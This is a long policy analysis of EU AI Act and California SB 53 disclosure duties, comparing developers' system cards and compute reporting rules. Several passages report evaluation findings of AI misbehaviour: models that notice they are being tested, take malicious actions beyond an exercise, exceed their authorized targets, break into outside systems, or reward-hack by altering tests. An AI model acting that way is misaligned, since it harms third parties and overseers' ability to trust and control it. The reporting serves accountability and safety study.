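Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it. In the year before that, companies already had duties, but the Commission could not fine them for neglecting them. According to a guide for businesses by RiskTemplate (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, and Article 101 of the Act applies whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation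 in California.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postpones the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but for general-purpose models it does not change the thresholds, Articles 53 and 55, the transition for older models, or Annexes XI and XII.

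The regulation slightly changes the Code's legal position. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, on the ground that a code has only limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice", a leftover from the old procedure, but the regulation's introductory text makes clear that providers can rely on a code the Commission has found adequate.

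The delay for high-risk systems could also affect who asks for the technical file. National authorities would mostly need the file to check high-risk products built on someone else's model, so they will have less reason to request it until the duties for those products apply. The regulation also makes the AI Office the only supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company or its affiliates build on their own model. The office will therefore usually supervise both a leading developer's chatbot and the model behind it.

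| Layer | Who receives it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 53; Annex XI, Section 1) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; open-source models exempt unless they pose systemic risk |
| Information for downstream providers (Article 53; Annex XII) | Companies that build on the model | Same as for the technical file |
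| Copyright policy (Article 53) | No required recipient | Placing any general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source ones |
| Training-data summary (Article 53) | The public | Same as for the copyright policy |
| Notification of systemic risk (Article 52) | The Commission | Reaching 10^25 operations, or learning that the model will |
| Evaluation, testing and system details (Annex XI, Section 2) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market |
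| Incident reports (Article 55) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk |
| Model Report (Code of Practice) | AI Office, without a request | A signatory places a model with systemic risk on the EU market |

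## What voluntary system cards contained before the laws applied

System cards from 2025 are the best available baseline for judging what the two laws changed. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the EU could not yet fine developers under the AI Act. Developers that published cards still decided most of the contents themselves.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they had made public. Of these, 34 concern how a company built its model, 30 the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 what happens once people use it. Each company was assessed on its flagship model as of May 2025, such as o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and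 agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The Index gives a company a point for a fact it has published anywhere, not only in its system card. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, wrote reports for the Index and could disclose new information in them. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, and those companies scored about half as high on average. Someone who read only a company's system card would probably have learned less than the company's score suggests.

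The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Three of the best-known publishers of system cards scored near the middle: Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35). The table shows the share of indicators that companies met on selected subjects.

| Subject | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
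| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Computing resources for training | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Who uses the model, and with what benefits | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
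| Basic facts such as size and architecture | 38% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Abilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Release process and terms | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Companies disclosed the most about their rules for customers and the least about how they had built their models. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report did not disclose the model's size or hardware, and withholding these details later became normal among the leading developers.

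Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results of risk tests at the time of release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclosed more about abilities than risks because good ability scores help sell a model, whereas published risks could help someone sue. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers.

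IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The score is weaker evidence about frontier companies, because IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on a training run has more to lose by disclosing how it was done.

Much of the steep drop from the 2024 average of 58 may come from changes to the scoring. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that had never taken part, and these tended to score badly.

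Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The GPT-4 system card explained how OpenAI enforced its usage policies, from automated detection to warnings and bans, while the o3 card contained much less about enforcement. Companies also became less willing to take part. Fourteen wrote reports for the Index in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached did so in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

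Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, also led the California Report and helped write the EU's Code of Practice, so he is not neutral on whether disclosure should be compulsory. But the Index publishes its indicators and the evidence for each score, so readers can check the scores themselves.

### How much the cards explained about their tests

A yes-or-no indicator can show that a company published a risk test, but not whether the published account is good enough to interpret the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined this for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It assessed the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped write. STREAM was published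 after the reports, so the developers could not have followed it.

At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but individual tests met fewer. In the o3 report, the best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests. Readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it was performing at the level of specialists.

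OpenAI's report on o3 used an easy version of a virology test, in which each question has a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models its harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did not conceal anything, since it had said which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But the report did not warn readers that the easier version might fail to detect an improvement.

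None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. In particular, none gave a sample question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a description of what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions. The EU's Code of Practice calls for all three, so on these points it goes beyond the best voluntary practice of spring 2025, at least in what officials receive.

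The problem extends well beyond weapons tests. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group both reported on the same thing, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside groups supplied 16.6%. These figures come from a database, so they may miss a setting that a company mentions deep in a long PDF.

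### The decline in reporting on bias and other social effects

Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards to expose unequal error rates. By 2025, many developers reported little about them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers had published with their models. The grades covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test.

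The developers' reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for studies by outsiders. The comparison somewhat favors the outsiders, because the researchers searched for outside studies by subject, and a study found by searching for bias tests is bound to contain one. The developers' score is still strikingly low, and only 8% of their reports included anything about the working conditions of data workers.

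A card can cover weapons thoroughly and include almost nothing about privacy. Anthropic's cards are among the fullest on safety, but the company averaged 0.51 across the seven subjects, below OpenAI at 0.74 and Google at 1.30.

Reporting on bias and environmental impact also declined over time, including within individual companies such as Google and Anthropic. In September 2025, the researchers interviewed ten people at developers about the reasons. One at a for-profit company said that bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate" the company played it down. The same person said evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This explanation fits the pattern in the reports, though ten anonymous interviews can't establish what the whole industry thinks.

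Cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can also emphasize performance over ethics. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten of them. All ten explained the quality of the model's data or test results, but none described how the developer protected the model against outside threats.

### What the fullest cards covered beyond the statutes

The leading developers' cards also contained a good deal that no legislature had asked for. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five frontier models. They found the most extensive safety tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and the most detailed reporting on the whole system in Anthropic's for Claude 4.5. Between them, these two cards covered several subjects that Mitchell and colleagues could hardly have foreseen in 2018:

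- **Alignment and deception.** Testers check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, and whether it misleads users or the people overseeing it.
- **Reward hacking.** In training, a model earns a reward for completing a task, and it may learn to collect the reward without doing the work. A coding model might alter the tests that its program is supposed to pass.
- **Sycophancy.** A sycophantic model agrees with users or praises them when it should correct them.
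- **Interpretability.** Researchers examine the calculations inside a model for signs of what it is doing, instead of relying only on its answers.
- **Model welfare.** Anthropic assessed whether the model might itself have interests or experiences that deserve moral concern.

Cards also commonly report how often a model refuses harmful requests, and sometimes how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The 186 release reports in the survey covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than the other six social subjects. One interviewee said this was because companies feared for their reputations.

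Parts of this list overlap with the law. A test of whether a model would deceive its overseers may be relevant to "evading control", which California counts among the sources of catastrophic risk, and to loss of control, which signatories of the EU Code must analyse. But neither law requires developers to publish anything on sycophancy, refusal rates or model welfare. A developer would have to cover reward hacking only if it treats it as part of a catastrophic or systemic risk. A software company choosing a coding model would still want to know about reward hacking, because it can produce code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

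Mamirov and colleagues also rated the documentation of 50 models automatically, with three language models voting on how complete it was. xAI scored about 80% in these ratings, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The two projects measure different things, and the automated one gives safety much more weight, but the gap is still too wide to rely on the automated ratings without checking them against the documents. Their survey of section headings is more useful. Across the five frontier documents and 100 cards from Hugging Face, they counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model. To compare two models, a reader first had to find where each developer had put the same information.

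### Late, missing and short cards

Two lapses in spring 2025 involved companies that normally published cards. In one, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March but did not publish its model card until mid-April, about three weeks later. Google said this was because the March release was experimental. During those weeks, people were using the model for ordinary work without the results of Google's safety tests. Google is also not on the Index's short list of companies that published risk results at release.

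In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The company said that GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That may have been a reasonable view of the risk, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But the company made the judgment alone, as the wording of the White House pledges allowed. A statute can also exempt a model, but through a rule that the developer did not write, such as SB 53's compute threshold.

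Image and video generators had larger gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked 14 widely used generators for public cards. Several, including Midjourney, Pika and Luma, had none. Of the cards that existed, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. *Position* cautions that a company may have safeguards it does not document.

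Cards also differed in length. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages, while Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published a month earlier, had six. Companies divide their material differently, so a short card may come with a separate safety report. A long card can also cover some topics poorly, as Anthropic's low score on social effects suggests.

### Whether voluntary disclosure was working

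Defenders of the voluntary system can point to considerable success. Although no law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic published risk results with their main releases, named outside evaluators and reported on subjects that legislators had not thought to include. The Transparency Index arguably understates this success, because it gives as much credit for an organisation chart or a list of the five largest business customers as for the results of a risk test. The companies were also learning from one another. Any developer could have met most of the STREAM criteria by following the best examples in its rivals' system cards.

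The argument against relying on voluntary cards is that they depended on each company's willingness to continue. Nine of the 13 companies in the Index did not publish risk results at release. OpenAI could skip a card by deciding that a model was not important enough, and companies could stop reporting on bias when the subject became politically awkward. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave no company more than a C+. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Those commitments cover more than system cards, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its findings suggest that companies loosen promises that no law makes them keep.

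The record supports critics who called voluntary system cards unreliable, but it also supports defenders who praised their content. The best cards contained more than California's law requires, so for their publishers the law mainly removes the option of publishing late or not at all. It does much less for readers interested in subjects that cards were already dropping, such as bias testing. Neither law requires developers to publish bias test results, so companies can still leave them out.

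## California's eleven items checked against system cards before and after 2026

The leading developers' system cards covered most of California's eleven items before SB 53 took effect. Two of the simplest items, supported languages and a way to contact the company, are the least visible. In Anthropic's documents, they are harder to find than the results of a weapons test. The later documents differ from the earlier ones mainly in form, with more precise dates, more detail about outside testing and information spread across more places.

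### The documents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, about five weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, fill 35 of its 153 pages, and the rest cover subjects from coding ability to model welfare. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, also has its own system card, and Anthropic (2026) summarizes the main facts in a table on its Transparency Hub, a part of its website about safety practices. Anthropic (2025) was already publishing such tables there in June 2025, nearly four months before California's governor signed SB 53.

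OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 as a long web page with more than 40 figures and a dated log of changes. By the end of that month, OpenAI had corrected some health scores, clarified what its alignment tests could show, and added appendices on two related models and a product that runs on Astra. Its flagship card the previous summer was for GPT-5, and Mamirov and colleagues had singled out that card for its extensive safety tests.

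Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* in November 2025, before the law took effect, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026, after it did. Both begin with the same standard introduction. Google has since published a card for a newer flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists as updated on 13 October 2026. The two Pro cards are useful for a before-and-after comparison because little else had time to change between them.

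A developer may publish some items elsewhere, so an item's absence from a card does not prove a violation. For most items, a single sentence deep in a long card can be enough. The table therefore records what a reader finds in the obvious places, such as covers, tables of contents, summary tables and the sections on each subject. Anthropic's entries refer to Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's to GPT-6 Astra and Google's to Gemini 3 Pro.

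| Item | Before 2026 | September 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's website | Anthropic: address on the cover | OpenAI: the card is a page on the company's site | Already standard |
| 2. Means of contact | Anthropic: no entry in the table of contents | Anthropic: no row in the summary table | Still hard to find |
| 3. Release date | Anthropic and Google DeepMind: month of the card | OpenAI: exact day. Anthropic: month, in the summary table | Already standard, but not always exact |
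| 4. Supported languages | Anthropic: a multilingual test, but no section listing languages | Anthropic: no row in the summary table | Still hard to find |
| 5. Types of output | Anthropic: described as a language model, with no section on outputs | Anthropic: text and diagrams, in the summary table | Clearest outside the card |
| 6. Intended uses | Google DeepMind: more information than in earlier cards | Anthropic: general tasks, in the summary table | Already standard, in loose wording |
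| 7. Restrictions on use | Anthropic: link to the usage policy | Anthropic: link to the usage policy | Already standard, by link |
| 8. Assessments of catastrophic risk | Anthropic: 35 pages on weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks | OpenAI: a section on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Already standard |
| 9. Results | Anthropic: scores, and a conclusion for each formal threshold | OpenAI: scores, and a risk level for each subject | Already standard |
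| 10. Outside evaluators | Anthropic: names, subjects and a section of their own | OpenAI: names, findings and some conditions of access | Already standard, with more detail in the later card |
| 11. Other steps under the framework | Anthropic: account of the release decision | OpenAI: account of safeguards for internal use | Already standard, but not as a list |

None of the eleven rows shows an item that clearly entered the cards because of the law.

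### Website, release date and means of contact

Developers meet the first item, a web address, with little effort. Anthropic printed its address on the cover of the Opus 4.5 card and again, in July 2026, on the cover of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

The release date is less straightforward, because the date on a card's cover is that of the card, not of the model's release. Anthropic's covers have become more exact. The Opus 4.5 cover gives only a month, but the Opus 5 cover gives 24 July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 1 September 2026. However, the summary table for Opus 5.5 gives the model's release date only as "September 2026". A "date" normally means a particular day, and without one a reader cannot check whether the developer published the report by the time it released the model. OpenAI makes the release date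 of GPT-6 Astra clear by dating the card 3 September and stating in it that the company is releasing the model "today".

Later updates can make it harder to tell when a card first appeared. Google DeepMind's index gives only one date for each card, which may be when it was published or when it was updated. The index lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025, although Google first published that card in April. The cards for Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra preserve more of the history because their change logs date each correction.

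California's second item, a way to contact the developer, would take only one line, but it is harder to find than the date. Neither the table of contents in the Opus 4.5 card nor the summary table for Opus 5.5 has an entry for it. A reader could start from the web address on the cover, but if that counted as a means of communication, the second item would add nothing to the first. A card published as a web page can meet the requirement more easily because the surrounding site can offer a contact link, though it is debatable whether that link is part of the report.

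The contact item is useful because a researcher who discovers that a model gives dangerous instructions needs somewhere to send the finding. But an ordinary customer-service form would probably meet the requirement, even if nobody on the safety team read the message.

### Languages, outputs, uses and restrictions

The table of contents in the Opus 4.5 card has no section on supported languages, and the later summary table has no row for them. The card does have a section on MMMLU, a test of academic knowledge in several languages. A good MMMLU score shows that a model can answer questions in Hindi, for instance, but doesn't establish that the company supports its use in Hindi, which could involve running safety tests in that language or helping customers when something goes wrong. Anthropic also reported results for a "multilingual" coding test, but the languages there are programming languages.

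Developers may avoid listing a model's supported languages because it is unclear which ones to include. A model learns from text in many languages at once, and its ability usually declines gradually as the available text in a language decreases. A company that lists 20 languages has to explain why it left out others, but listing 100 may seem to promise quality it has not checked. Even a rough list would still help a clinic that wants to use a model with patients who speak Somali.

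Anthropic's web table is clearer about types of output than the start of its card. The opening pages of the Opus 4.5 card describe a large language model but have no separate entry for what it produces. The summary table for Opus 5.5 lists text, dictated speech and images as inputs, and text, including diagrams, as output. The general description in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card calls the Gemini 3 series "natively multimodal", which does not by itself make clear whether a model can create images or only interpret them.

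Descriptions of intended uses tend to merge with descriptions of strengths. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.5 as especially capable in software engineering and in operating tools and computers. Its later table describes Opus 5.5 as suited to "conversation, analysis, coding, and creative tasks", which excludes very little. Anthropic is more specific about Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026 that it built for high-volume work such as summarizing and using a web browser. OpenAI put some of its most concrete examples in a product announcement, as California's rule allows. *GPT-6 Astra* mentions filling out online forms and updating customer records.

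Restrictions usually appear as a link. The relevant section of the Opus 4.5 card is one sentence referring readers to Anthropic's usage policy, and the table for Opus 5.5 does the same in four words. A link keeps the card short and leads to the current rules, but someone reading the card a year later may see rules that did not exist when the model came out, unless the company keeps old versions of the policy.

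Some restrictions are built into the product. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI describes stricter rules in GPT-6 Astra for users who are, or appear to be, under 18. Customers can learn more about what the model will refuse from these descriptions than from a link to a policy.

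### Assessments of catastrophic risk and their results

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more than a summary here. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic explains why it chose each of many tests, what score would cause concern and how the model did. It concluded that Opus 4.5 could not do the whole job of a junior AI researcher and could not help a moderately capable state bioweapons program match the best such programs.

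Anthropic also disclosed how narrow the margin for its first conclusion had become. The model scored 0.604 on one set of AI research tasks, and Anthropic could have ruled out the danger on the score alone only if it had been below 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace a junior researcher. On biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that the evidence was "less clear" than it would like. SB 53 would have allowed a much shorter statement that the model had not crossed either threshold.

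OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's level in each of the three subjects its Preparedness Framework tracks: Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry; and below High in AI self-improvement. The card also compares individual test scores with expert results. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, against a threshold of 31% that OpenAI based on the performance of strong human experts. On another test, Astra scored 63.33% and passed the 80% threshold only when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI says it does this to avoid underestimating a model that knows an answer but declines to give it.

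None of this is a new kind of disclosure. OpenAI had published a conclusion about biological threats in its card for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and Anthropic's detailed account of Opus 4.5 also came before the law applied. The definition of the risk did need attention, because California's bar for a catastrophe is far lower than the one in the Opus 4.5 card. In that card, Anthropic describes a catastrophe as an incident that kills thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because Anthropic was so unsure that a cyberattack could do that much harm, its Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities.

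Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for cyber abilities anyway, so the difference left no gap in that card. Another developer with a similarly high bar might have skipped the subject. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk as the state defines it, which includes a billion-dollar cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This is one of the few places where the law could change the content of an assessment that a careful company already publishes.

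### Outside evaluators

Developers named outside evaluators long before the law. OpenAI's GPT-4 card described a test by the Alignment Research Center in 2023. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic states that it ran most tests itself and labels the ones that others ran. A short section names two government evaluators, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and lists weapons, cyberattacks, the model's safeguards and misalignment as the areas they examined. Both were to receive a nearly complete copy of Anthropic's internal report on the model's abilities. The section does not state how long they had for testing or which version they tested.

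The card for GPT-6 Astra has more of this information. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In about 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model used, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

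OpenAI also published an unfavorable result from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where the internet seemed accidentally available. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently in a real network.

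OpenAI disclosed how much time and what access Apollo had, although legislators had dropped that requirement from SB 53. The law therefore probably does not explain the extra detail, or at least not all of it.

California's phrase "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" also allows a developer to count outside groups that only helped with its own tests. Several groups helped OpenAI in this way. SecureBio supplied the virology questions, Dyno Therapeutics developed a test on viral shells, and 14 outside experts gave opinions on where to set thresholds. Such help can improve a test, but it does not give the public an independent result. A useful summary would distinguish an evaluator that tested the model and reached its own conclusion from an expert who wrote questions for the developer.

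### Steps taken under the framework

Anthropic's best material for item 11 is its account of how it decided to release Opus 4.5. One team tested the model and wrote a report, which a separate team reviewed and criticized. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decided which level of protection the model needed. Anthropic says the policy sets out these steps.

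OpenAI's corresponding account for GPT-6 Astra covers use inside the company, where the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards because of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI encrypted stored versions of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it, and ran alignment tests that the model had to pass before employees could use it widely. It paused internal work that did not meet these rules. Because SB 53 keeps assessments of internal use confidential, OpenAI could have left much of this out.

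Both companies describe these steps in prose. To check whether a developer did everything it promised, a reader must find the promises in the framework and look for each one in the card. A table listing each promise beside the company's action would make this much easier, but California does not require one.

Even the choice of framework may be unclear. OpenAI presents Astra's risk results under its Preparedness Framework, but it wrote its separate Frontier Governance Framework with regulatory obligations in mind. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic introduces the risk tests of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 under the heading of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In these passages, neither company names SB 53 or marks which statements the law requires. The table of contents for the Opus 4.5 card has no section on SB 53 either, which is unsurprising for a document from 2025.

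Readers also have to follow references between documents. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 refers readers to its most recent Risk Report, a separate publication, for the safeguards and to the system card for the full tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a card from August 2026, refers to the previous model's card for data processing, hardware and software. This avoids repetition, but spreading information across documents can also produce figures that seem to conflict. OpenAI's launch post says that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs on a new test, while the system card gives 55.4% for what appears to be the same test at maximum reasoning effort.

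### Why a difference does not show that the law caused it

Google's cards show why it is hard to attribute changes to SB 53. In November 2025, about seven weeks after the governor signed the law, Google DeepMind announced that the Gemini 3 Pro card contained more essential information than its predecessors and mentioned the training data, distribution and intended uses. All three subjects are on the EU's list for technical documentation, but only intended uses is on California's. The EU's duties had applied since August. Google explained that the information would help developers who build on its models.

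The later Gemini 3.7 Flash card reflects the EU connection in describing access for "downstream providers", a term from the AI Act. This wording makes California's law a weaker explanation for why Google published the information, but it does not prove that EU law was the reason, since the Act lets a company give most of that information to customers privately.

In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then tightened its controls and designed a test in which a model facing a very hard task could cheat by attacking a planted target. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the target, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The Astra card would probably include the account of this test and much of the section on internal safeguards even without SB 53, because customers and officials wanted to know what OpenAI had changed.

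Anthropic changed its framework. Its 2025 card used the thresholds CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, whereas its 2026 summaries use CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons and refer to periodic Risk Reports. In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A new passage in a later card might therefore reflect a change in policy, a capability the previous model lacked, or an incident.

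Contact details and language lists would be better evidence of the law's influence, because they have little to do with new abilities or accidents and companies had no strong reason of their own to add them in 2026. If several developers had added both to their cards around 1 January, SB 53 would be the natural explanation. Anthropic's summary table for Opus 5.5 shows no such change. Comparing cards with those for models just below California's compute threshold would also help, because those models have the same kinds of developers and customers but the statute does not apply to them.

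The law may have affected a system card even if the card looks the same in 2026 as in 2025, because the developer might have shortened it without the law.

### Whether the law only codifies existing practice

There is a strong case that SB 53 merely codifies what companies like Anthropic already did, and Anthropic made this argument when it supported the bill. Its system card for Opus 4.5 already had material for all four required summaries, so a company like Anthropic may need to add little more than a list of languages and an email address.

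Supporters cite this as evidence that the law is easy to obey, while sceptics conclude from it that the law accomplishes little, since the companies with the best cards would have published them anyway.

A voluntary practice lasts only as long as the company wants it to. According to its own card, Anthropic left a dedicated section on general abilities out of five system cards in a row before Opus 4.5, then brought it back. It wanted to keep the cards focused on safety, which was sensible, and it still published the results in launch posts. But it could have dropped the section on weapons tests just as freely. After 1 January 2026, a large developer that releases a frontier model without a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments breaks the law.

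This reply is convincing about whether a report exists and when it appears, but less so about what the report contains, because the developer can rewrite the framework on which the report's summaries depend. The statute, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require anyone to approve the justification.

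In 2025, a company that stopped testing whether its models could find new software vulnerabilities could leave that section out of its next system card without explanation. Now, if its framework commits it to that test, the company must either run the test and summarize the result or change the framework and publicly explain why. But if the framework commits it only to "appropriate cyber evaluations", the company can switch to an easier test and still publish a compliant report.

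## Training compute and energy figures

California does not require release reports to state how much compute, time or electricity was used to train a model. EU law requires all three figures, but only in the technical file that officials may request.

### The fields in the technical file

Annex XI requires providers to document the computing resources used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Model Documentation Form, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), specifies how precise each number must be and who may see it.

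| Figure | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days, and days of work by each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | A range: under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or longer |
| Training compute | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | Same |
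| Compute for a sample task after training | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Same |
| How the provider measured or estimated compute and energy | A description | Same |

Companies that build on the model receive none of these figures through the Form.

National authorities learn a model's training compute only to the nearest power of ten, but its training energy to two significant figures. An official who knows which chips the developer used could work out a much better estimate of the compute from the energy figure.

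A provider may write "N/A" for training energy if it lacks critical information from the company that supplied the chips or computing time, and should then state what kind of information is missing. For instance, a developer that rents chips may not know how much electricity the data centre used for cooling. But the Form also allows an estimate based on computing resources, and a developer normally knows how many chips it rented and for how long, so few should need to write "N/A".

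The sample task concerns inference, which means running the finished model. Providers report the number of operations on the Form instead of the electricity used, because electricity use depends on the data centre and hardware as well as the model. Each provider chooses the task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and names the hardware. Officials will have trouble comparing models if providers choose different tasks.

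The Act allows the Commission to prescribe methods of measurement, and until it does, each provider describes its own. The Commission held a consultation on the subject from April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that the study behind the consultation may also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. Many candidate methods exist. An overview by the G7 French Presidency (2026) includes a framework from the engineering body IEEE that covers training and inference and separates AI work from other work on shared machines.

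### Which operations count

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider must count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

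The wider definition includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A model that uses 9 × 10^24 operations for parameter updates, which is below the EU threshold, could therefore exceed it if generating synthetic data took another 2 × 10^24. A developer that starts from existing parameters must also include the compute used to train them.

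The Commission's count of training compute leaves out tests, red teaming, failed experiments, and exploratory research that only added to staff knowledge. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs. A small, capable model can therefore have a low compute total even if it owes much of its ability to a parent trained with 10^26 operations.

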